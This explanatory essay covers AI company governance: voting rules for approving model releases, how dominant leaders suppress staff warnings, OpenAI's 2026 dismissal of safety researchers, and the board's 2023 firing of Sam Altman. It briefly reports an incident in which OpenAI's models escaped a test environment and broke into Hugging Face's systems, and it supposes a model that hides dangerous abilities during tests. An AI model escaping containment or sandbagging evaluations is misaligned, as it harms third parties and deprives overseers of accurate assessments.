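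Bostrom and colleagues explain that as a group grows, the average of its members' estimates tends to get closer to the truth, while the highest estimate gets further above it. When anyone can act alone, only the highest estimate matters, so the effect is roughly the reverse of Condorcet's theorem.

Competition makes strict rules inside each company less harmful to the public, because when one company wrongly blocks a safe model, another will probably offer something similar. Sah and Stiglitz compared a market economy, loosely, to a polyarchy made up of hierarchies. With five companies that each require two approvals, the chance that at least one releases a given kind of safe model is 99%. If each requires three, the chance is still 97%, while the chance of a dangerous release falls to 4%. A company that blocks a safe model still loses the sales, which gives it a reason to be less strict than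 would be best for everyone.

Shared mistakes make a dangerous release less likely across companies, although they make one more likely inside a committee. If five companies had one judge each and always made the same mistakes, the chance of a dangerous release would be 20%, not 67%. The chance for real companies is probably somewhere in between, since they use some of the same tests but have different staff and incentives.

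This is an argument for concentrating judgment, at least across companies. Bostrom and colleagues note that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide for everyone, would remove the group's bias towards acting. In the example, one judge deciding for all five companies would cut the chance of a dangerous release from 67% to 20%. But nobody would correct that judge's mistakes, and a binding majority vote among the five would cut the chance further, to about 6%. The argument also doesn't support a chief executive who dominates one company, because the other four can still act.

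Vetoes can produce the reverse problem. If five people must all approve a safe release and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it 67% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a version of the same curse and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

The historical record provides a serious objection to restraining people who act alone. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede their principle might not have done well if people had always followed it. Dissidents and inventors often acted against the views of their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies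 may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. The objection seems stronger for disclosure than for release, and a rule that stops one person from releasing a model could still let that person report a danger.

### What the model leaves out

Delay weakens the case for a second approval. Sah and Stiglitz note that reviewing projects one after another takes longer than reviewing them simultaneously, and that a project can lose value if competitors act first, as in a race for a patent. If the delay from a second review reduces the value of every proposal by D, the review is justified only when H exceeds 9G + 62.5D. A loss of a tenth of G would raise the threshold from 9G to about 15G, which matters for routine releases but hardly at all for possible catastrophes. A company may still resist a second review if it expects to bear only part of the harm. If it counted only a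 tenth of H, it would want the review only when H exceeded 90G, even without any delay.

The judges may also differ in skill, in which case some deference to the better ones is sensible. Grofman and colleagues report that the best voting rule gives more weight to more accurate judges. If three judges are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the most accurate one should decide alone. But if the weakest improves from 55% to 65%, an ordinary majority vote is better.

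When the stakes are high, a veto can be useful even if the colleague who holds it has worse judgment than the leader. Suppose 10% of proposed releases are dangerous and the two judge independently. The leader approves 90% of safe releases and 10% of dangerous ones, while the colleague approves 70% and 30%. The veto is then worth having if the harm from a dangerous release is more than about 35 times the gain from a safe one. It is also hard to know whose judgment deserves more weight, because nobody has a long record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes, and a leader's reputation may rest on something else.

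The leader may have chosen the other judges too. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A capable leader tends to choose capable colleagues, but a poor one may fill the committee with people unlikely to catch the leader's mistakes.

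Sharing a decision can also make people less careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of large, anonymous bodies may feel less responsible and make less effort, although discussion can also improve their judgment. In the two-person example, if the judges err independently, each one's error rate on dangerous releases would have to rise from 20% to about 45% before the pair let through as many as one careful judge. That margin is smaller if each judge assumes that the other has read the test results, because their mistakes will then tend to coincide.

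Judges can also defer for strategic reasons. Under a two-person rule, a judge's objection changes the outcome only if the other judge has approved. A judge with doubts might therefore assume that the colleague has approved, treat that approval as evidence of safety, and approve too. With H at 5G, this reasoning would turn a justified no into a yes, because the odds of safety are 2.25 to 1 on the judge's own evidence but 9 to 1 with the colleague's approval added. If both judges reason this way, they may approve a release that each would have rejected alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that people often vote this way, including that many care about giving their honest opinion.

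The probabilities in these examples are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often executives at AI companies approve dangerous models or how often their colleagues defer to them, and real approval rules are more complicated than a vote between two or three people. The thresholds of 9G and 36G depend on the error rates and the share of dangerous proposals. Other results hold much more generally. If the existing judges remain as careful as before, requiring another approval cannot increase the number of dangerous releases, but it won't reduce the number either if the new judge always agrees with the leader.

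## How a dominant leader affects dissent and the assessment of risk

The people who approve a release can consider only the warnings that reach them. Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds signs that a new model hides dangerous abilities during tests. The finding will affect the release only if the researcher reports it, the managers in between pass it on without softening it, the person who decides takes it seriously, and the meeting leaves time to discuss it. If a warning has an 80% chance of getting through each of these four steps, it has only a 41% chance of getting through all of them. A dominant leader can lower the odds at every step without telling anyone to keep quiet.

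### Warnings that nobody voices

*Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) argues that silence in companies is often collective. Senior managers who fear criticism, or who think they know best and that disagreement is unhealthy, tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to report bad news. Employees compare experiences, conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and teach this to newcomers. The paper did not test this theory, but Morrison, Milliken and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees of ordinary companies, and 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them.

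The sample is small, at forty people, and "at least once" could mean anything from a single awkward meeting to years of fear. Still, an employee who worries mainly about reputation can stay silent without being threatened. That worry could be stronger under a charismatic leader, whose followers may mistake an objection for disloyalty.

When staff are afraid to object, the leader can also underestimate the risk. Suppose that 10% of proposed releases are dangerous, that staff would speak up about 90% of those, and that they never raise false alarms. If nobody objects to a release, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1%. If fear means that staff would speak up about only 30% of dangerous releases, the chance falls only to about 7%. A leader who reasons well from the available evidence but doesn't know that staff are afraid will still estimate about 1%, which is less than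 a sixth of the actual risk.

### Warnings that lose force on the way up

People who do speak up may leave out the worst part. In an experiment that Rosen and Tesser published in 1970, participants who took a telephone message for someone else were more likely to pass it on in full when the news was good. Psychologists call this reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. The participants had no boss to please, so the effect doesn't depend on hierarchy, though a hierarchy gives it more chances to occur.

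When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while its managers put it at roughly 1 in 100,000. His figures don't show how this gap arose. Managers may have softened what the engineers told them, or they may have made their own estimates without asking the engineers.

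At an AI company, a researcher might write that the tests could not rule out a dangerous ability, and a manager might shorten this to say that the tests found no evidence of one. Both could be true, but the shorter version sounds reassuring. Successive drafts of a safety report would show whether this happens, but companies rarely publish drafts. A senior employee can avoid the problem by writing directly to the directors, as OpenAI's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, did in memos criticising Altman in 2023, but few researchers have that access.

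### Warnings that the leader hears and discounts

A leader can also hear a warning in full and give it little weight. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies of how power affects the use of advice. In one, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. In the other three, participants made judgments and could revise them after receiving advice. According to NYU Stern, where two of the researchers worked, people with more power took less advice, mainly because they were more confident in their first judgment. Their final answers were less accurate than if they had used more of the advice.

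A small change in how much weight a leader gives to advice can reverse a decision. Suppose a company will not release a model if the chance of serious harm exceeds 5%. The chief executive's first estimate is 1%, and a researcher's is 21%. A chief executive who moves 30% of the way towards the researcher's estimate ends at 7% and blocks the release. One who moves only 10% ends at 3% and approves it, despite also having taken the researcher's advice into account.

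Discounting advice is sometimes right, because the researcher giving it may be wrong. See and colleagues could measure accuracy because their task had correct answers. An executive judging the chance of an unprecedented accident has no correct answer to check against, so misplaced confidence can last much longer.

### Warnings that the meeting has no room for

A leader can also crowd out warnings by talking. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reported three studies in which formal leaders who felt more powerful dominated the conversation, and their teams communicated less and performed worse. The first study put 106 students into 20 teams for a computer simulation of an Everest expedition (described in the Institute for Public Relations' *Power, Leadership Communication, and Organizational Culture*). Each climber has some information that the others lack,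 so a team that leaves the talking to its leader will miss part of what it needs.

The effect appeared only when the talkative person was the formal leader, because it depended on the others giving way. This suggests that a leader's formal position does more to silence a meeting than a forceful manner does, although the studies did not test leaders who had both a formal position and devoted followers. The findings warrant some caution because the first study had only 20 teams, all made up of students, and because Harvard concluded that one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, had committed misconduct in four other papers, which she denies.

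Evidence from real boardrooms is rarer. In *Setting the tone to get their way*, Tuggle, Borgholthaus and colleagues (2024) used text analysis to measure the emotional tone of discussions about taking risks in transcripts of board meetings at 88 public companies, covering 197 chief executives over 20 years. They could not give the chief executives a personality test, so they inferred narcissism from how prominently company reports displayed each one's photograph, how much more each earned than other executives, and how often press releases mentioned them.

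In one study, boards discussed risk-taking more positively when a narcissistic chief executive also chaired the board, and this tone helped the chief executive put more resources into risky strategies. The Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the study, says a chair can influence a discussion by choosing which directors speak, bringing in outside experts who favour the idea, or holding the meeting somewhere pleasant. A chair can also influence the board without hiding a warning from it, for example by giving a plan's supporters an hour and the safety team the last ten minutes.

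However, this is a correlation, and the measures of narcissism are rough. A modest leader of a very successful company might also be well paid and get a lot of publicity, and might bring the board risky proposals that deserve enthusiasm. Companies that agree to share their transcripts may be more open than most. Among the leaders of frontier AI companies, Mark Zuckerberg both runs Meta and chairs its board, though holding both posts isn't evidence of narcissism.

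### What remains of groupthink

The best-known account of how groups suppress doubt is the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, set out in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. His main example was the Kennedy administration's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He thought the danger was greater when the leader announced a preference early, and he advised leaders to hold back their own views and ask members to criticise every plan.

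Later researchers found the evidence for the full theory of groupthink weak. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, objected that most of it came from case studies of decisions already known to have failed. A researcher who looks for suppressed doubts in a disaster will usually find some, but might find just as many in a success. Historians of a failure also rely on participants who may want to say they had doubts all along.

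Tests of the separate parts of Janis's theory of groupthink gave mixed results. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) rated historical decisions on a standard set of descriptions. They found that faults in how the group worked, which in Janis's theory include a leader who isn't impartial, predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but close ties between members did not. In a 1977 laboratory experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than groups whose leaders pushed their own solution, but it made no difference how close-knit the groups were.

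The evidence gives fairly good reason to worry about a leader who states a conclusion first, and much less reason to worry about friendship or a shared mission. Several AI companies began as small groups of colleagues with strong common beliefs, but that history alone does not show that they judge risks badly.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

None of these studies took place inside an AI company. The most detailed public dispute about dissent at such a company began around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine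 the incident.

The researchers and the company disagree about why the researchers were fired. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its policies on handling information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company did not give details or link the dismissals to METR. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

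The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets. He denied leaking any and called the dismissals a pretext. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email.

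Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied more fully in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety decisions. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's working norms. According to the letter, Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

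The three dismissed researchers were mainly concerned for the people still at OpenAI. In their letter, they described former colleagues as "afraid to speak" and argued that if conduct that was normal last month can now lead to sudden dismissal, nobody knows what is allowed. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The memo expressed strong agreement with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but the company said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

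Both sides could be partly right, because the company's denial concerns its motive and the researchers' warning concerns the effect. Employees respond to what they think happened, so a justified dismissal that the company cannot explain, perhaps for legal or privacy reasons, can frighten them as much as an unjustified one. But the three researchers had already left, had a personal stake in the dispute, and offered no survey or count of how many colleagues had become more cautious.

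It is also unclear what the episode shows about dominant leaders. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him of the decision, and none of the three said that Altman had ordered it. Institutions can discourage dissent through ordinary managers and confidentiality rules, with or without a dominant leader.

### A letter that the bosses signed too

In July 2026, two months before the dismissals, many AI company employees publicly signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" that progress. It had 1,171 signatures at first, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

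The letter is weaker evidence than it first appears that staff were not afraid to speak. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta AI's chief scientist, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. As Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the letter did not ask any company to slow down at that point. It blamed competition rather than any executive's decisions. Employees could therefore sign it without contradicting their boss, and Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with Amodei.

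The share of staff who signed also varied a lot between companies. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided early signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and got 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. Anthropic's staff may have been more worried, or Amodei's signature may have encouraged them to sign. If it did, the letter reflects a leader's influence as much as his employees' independence.

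Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to coordinate to slow down the race. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might become urgent. These comments are better evidence of open disagreement than the letter, since neither company had endorsed anything so strong. But they came before the October dismissals, so they cannot show whether staff felt equally free to disagree afterwards.

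### Public criticism at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have also criticised the company by name. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

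Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (getting an AI far more capable than people to pursue the goals its developers intend) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said two current Anthropic employees had publicly backed Coxon. Neither company had replied to the agency's questions when the report appeared, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

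Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic's product might kill everyone and that nobody there knows how to prevent it. Few companies have a senior employee who would say this, and it counts against the idea that Anthropic's staff are too frightened to speak. But the warning did not contradict the general view of the chief executive, Amodei, who also talks about catastrophic risks and called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation. A harder test would be whether a serving employee could publicly oppose a particular release that Amodei had approved.

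In Coxon's account, a warning can also pass all four steps and still not change the decision. He said researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. A chief executive who thinks the same way could hear every objection, believe it, and release the model anyway. Making it easier to speak up would not solve that problem, nor would replacing the chief executive with someone facing the same competition.

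### When a leader makes warnings count for more

A powerful leader who cares about safety can also make a warning more likely to be acted on. A researcher has to convince only one person, who can stop a release without winning over the sales department. A weaker chief executive could act on fewer objections, even if staff raised more of them. Staff may also be more willing to speak up if they expect the leader to act.

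Some evidence suggests that leaders can encourage people to speak. In one of their studies, Tost and colleagues found that the harm from a leader's sense of power disappeared when the leader was reminded that every member had something to contribute. *Beware the Long-Winded Leader*, from the Association for Psychological Science, attributes this to self-interest, since talkative leaders keep a discussion open once they learn that listening will help them. TIAS's *When leaders speak all others are silent* advises leaders to invite contributions explicitly, and cites Amy Edmondson's work on operating theatres. Edmondson (2003) studied 16 surgical teams learning a new heart procedure and found that the most effective leaders explained why the change mattered and played down differences in status so that nurses and technicians would speak up.

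Inspiring people and inviting criticism are different skills. Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees' willingness to suggest improvements was more consistently related to how open their manager was than to how inspiring and visionary the manager was. So a chief executive's speeches about AI risk are weak evidence that employees can safely challenge the executive's judgment.

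A leader's concern for safety may also help some warnings more than others. A leader worried about biological weapons might welcome every report on them but dismiss a colleague who thinks the company's favourite safety technique doesn't work. Staff who believe their company is more responsible than its rivals may also hesitate to say anything that would weaken the company.

Employees have some power of their own. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an opinion article by a venture capitalist, argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that companies cannot risk losing them, and that they influence AI more than their chief executives do. It mentions pay packages of $5 million a year or more. But it concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and a threat to resign works only if enough colleagues join in. OpenAI's staff used such a threat in 2023 to bring their chief executive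 back, so employees' power can strengthen a leader's position as well as limit it.

### What data would separate the two effects

Comparing the risk estimates that reviewers give aloud in a meeting with ones they wrote down beforehand would help show whether a leader suppresses warnings or strengthens them. If the spoken estimates move towards the leader's only when the leader speaks first, the leader is probably suppressing disagreement. Reviewers can also change their minds for good reasons during a discussion, so a second private estimate after the meeting would help show whether they were persuaded. Counting objections would be less informative, because staff may raise few out of fear or because the models are safe, and may raise many because they feel free to speak or because the leader is reckless.

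A log would show what happens after someone objects to a decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that companies publish how many decisions they recorded and how many of those were challenged, changed after a challenge, or stopped. They consider the number of changed decisions the most informative, because a good objection can improve a decision before anyone has to stop it. They would leave challengers' names out of the public summary so that junior staff could object without being punished.

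Such a log should distinguish objections that matched the leader's known views from those that went against them. Suppose a chief executive accepts 18 of 20 objections in a year. If those 18 asked for more of the safety testing that the chief executive already favoured, and the two rejected ones disputed the chief executive's judgment, the record shows very little openness to being wrong, despite the high acceptance rate.

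OpenAI could test the claim of a chill by comparing how many safety concerns staff raised internally before and after the October dismissals, and by anonymously surveying staff about how many they had kept to themselves. The three researchers' claim would be much more convincing if reports fell while unspoken concerns rose, and other AI companies saw no similar change. If neither number changed much, the company's account of its culture would be much more convincing instead. AI companies publish very little data of this kind, so outsiders have to judge mainly from open letters, resignations and dismissals, which leave out the employees who said nothing and stayed.

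## Why OpenAI's board could not make its dismissal of Sam Altman last

In 2023, OpenAI's board received warnings about the chief executive, Sam Altman, and acted on them by dismissing him on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday night the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had removed him were about to lose their seats. They had the legal power to dismiss him throughout, but no way to keep the company together without him.

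### The board and its powers

Six people sat on the board of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that then governed all of OpenAI's activities, including its for-profit business. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) described these three as independent and said they held no shares in the company.

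Investors had unusually little formal power over the board. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders could vote the directors out, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Elon Musk's lawyers paid to testify in 2026, said a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission.

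In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He thought it unfeasible until several directors left and the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Even then, only four of the six directors supported removal, so one change of mind would have produced a tie.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

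On 17 November, the four removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Brockman off the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no examples. They appointed the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. Brockman could have stayed as president but resigned the same day. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), he said that Murati was the only member of management who had known in advance.

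By Saturday, the press was reporting that the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea. He said the other directors were much more supportive and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner publicly disputed this, saying that she was not responsible for the call with Anthropic and that he was wrong about the other directors' support (Marketing AI Institute quotes her reply). The talks ended quickly because of what Sutskever called practical obstacles.

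Murati, meanwhile, tried to rehire Altman. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. The same day, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories wrote that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI and that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to move. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had helped to organise the dismissal, also signed.

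Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatories out of 700 employees, or about 96%. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, reported that nearly all of roughly 770 employees had signed. The counts may differ because people were still adding their names, but even 670 out of 770 would be 87%.

By Tuesday, Altman was texting Microsoft's executives about possible directors, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. He proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president thought Summers was too risky. Altman was not keen on the arrangement either, but said he would accept it to save the company and asked whether the executives could accept it too. OpenAI announced an agreement that night with those three as directors and Taylor as chair.

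On 29 November, OpenAI made Altman's return official. Murati went back to her old job, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were no longer directors.

### The WilmerHale review

In December, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024 but did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop noted in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

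According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had acted quickly and had not warned the people most affected, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

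A board may have good reason to dismiss a chief executive even when nothing obliges it to, so WilmerHale's findings were not an acquittal, although some coverage made them sound like one. One example is the headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), though the article's text was more careful. WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately stated the directors' reasons. The directors therefore evidently believed that Altman had not been candid, but the summary does not settle whether they were right.

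The dispute is still relevant to safety despite the finding about safety, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them will struggle to oversee any release, even if no particular product worries them. Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024)).

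Taylor and Summers chose the law firm. They had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a damning report would have made that agreement look like a mistake. However, Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

### The New Yorker investigation

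In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, drawing on two sets of documents that Sutskever and Dario Amodei had compiled at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The alleged incidents included offering two people the same job and misleading colleagues about safety requirements. The reporters acknowledged that neither set contained a conclusive piece of evidence.

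The article also criticised the WilmerHale review, in passages that TheZvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary very critical of Altman. Many current and former employees said they were shocked that OpenAI had disclosed so little. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called that claim an outright lie. Some board members told the reporters that doubts about the review might require another investigation.

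When Altman became chief executive, he informally agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. All three confirmed the pact. Altman disputed the suggestion that he had traded it for the job, and Brockman said Altman had volunteered the promise. The directors were alarmed when they later learned of it, since choosing the chief executive was their responsibility. The pact was no help in 2023, because it required both men to agree and only Sutskever wanted Altman to go.

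### Testimony in the Musk trial

Much of the sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit by Musk, a co-founder who had once sought control of OpenAI and now ran a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission and asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

Toner testified that no single event led to the dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. Murati said he told different people opposite things and set executives against each other. When a lawyer asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by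 the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always" (The Standard).

Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had collected evidence for about a year. He prepared the 52-page memo because the independent directors had asked for supporting evidence.

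Sutskever's deposition showed that much of that evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One section of the memo concerned whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review, but Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He had not questioned several people the memo named as witnesses, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. He still held the same view of Altman, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

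The witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats in the dispute, and Murati and Sutskever had both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI. But Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which gave him a strong financial reason not to damage its chief executive. Several people who worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts, which makes those accounts somewhat more credible, although they had shared information with one another. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always been honest in their direct dealings, and Taylor said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest.

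Altman denied the accusations under oath, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

The verdict did not resolve this disagreement. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits of his complaint, as Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, and might not have settled whether Altman misled his directors.

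### The right to dismiss and the threat to leave

The board had the right to fire Altman but did not control what made OpenAI valuable. Employees could resign, investors could withhold money, and Microsoft, which supplied much of the computing power, was offering to hire every employee. This made the dispute a bargaining problem, in which each side's strength depends on what happens if they fail to agree.

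Suppose the directors score each outcome by how well it serves OpenAI's mission. A new chief executive with the staff intact scores 10, Altman's return under a new board scores 4, and a mass departure to Microsoft scores 1. If the staff carry out their threat to leave with probability p, refusing to give in has an average score of 10(1 − p) + p, or 10 − 9p, which is higher than 4 only if p is below two-thirds. So the directors could rationally give in without being certain that the staff would leave, even if they still believed they had been right to dismiss Altman.

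Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to quit easier to believe, because they could move together and keep working for Altman. Otherwise, hundreds of people would have had to look for jobs separately, and a researcher's work is often worth much less without the rest of the team. A merger with Anthropic might have given OpenAI new leaders, but it could not have stopped the staff from leaving.

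The threat would have been weaker if the directors had been willing to let the company collapse. Sutskever recalled a meeting where executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. If a director in the example gave a mass departure a score of 5 instead of 1, refusing Altman's return would always be better than accepting it. But Microsoft's offer also weakened the case for letting OpenAI collapse, because the researchers could have continued the same work at a company with no nonprofit board to oversee them.

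Altman also had reasons to settle. He testified that he had been angry and at first did not want to return, but that he loved the mission and what the company had built. Piedmont Exedra reported that his main condition was a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". In return, he accepted a board that excluded him and kept D'Angelo, who had helped to remove him. The old directors therefore won some concessions, although Altman rejoined the board less than four months later.

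### How a few signatures can bring in the rest

The strength of the threat depended on how many people joined it. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how people decide whether to join a riot or a strike. In the model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone.

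Imagine ten employees deciding whether to sign a letter. Their thresholds are 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 9.

| Signatures so far | Who signs next | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The three with a threshold of 0 | 3 |
| 3 | The two with a threshold of 3 | 5 |
| 5 | The two with a threshold of 5 | 7 |
| 7 | The two with a threshold of 7 | 9 |
| 9 | The one with a threshold of 9 | 10 |

All ten sign, although only three would have signed on their own. Now suppose one of those three has a threshold of 3 instead. Two people sign, nobody is willing to be third, and the letter fails. The total falls from ten signatures to two because one person became more hesitant, although the other nine hold the same opinions as before.

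An outside job offer can make up for the missing signature. If the offer makes signing less risky and lowers every threshold above 0 by one, the two remaining committed employees are enough to bring in the other eight. A convincing explanation from the board could instead raise those thresholds by one, and a letter that began with three committed signers would then stop at those three.

Almost everyone in a workforce can sign a letter even if most of them have only a mild preference. At OpenAI, some signatures probably influenced staff more than others. Murati and other senior executives headed the list, which probably encouraged people who would not have followed a junior colleague. Sutskever's signature showed the staff that the group behind the dismissal had split. As more people signed, staying off the list may have become uncomfortable for anyone who expected Altman to return.

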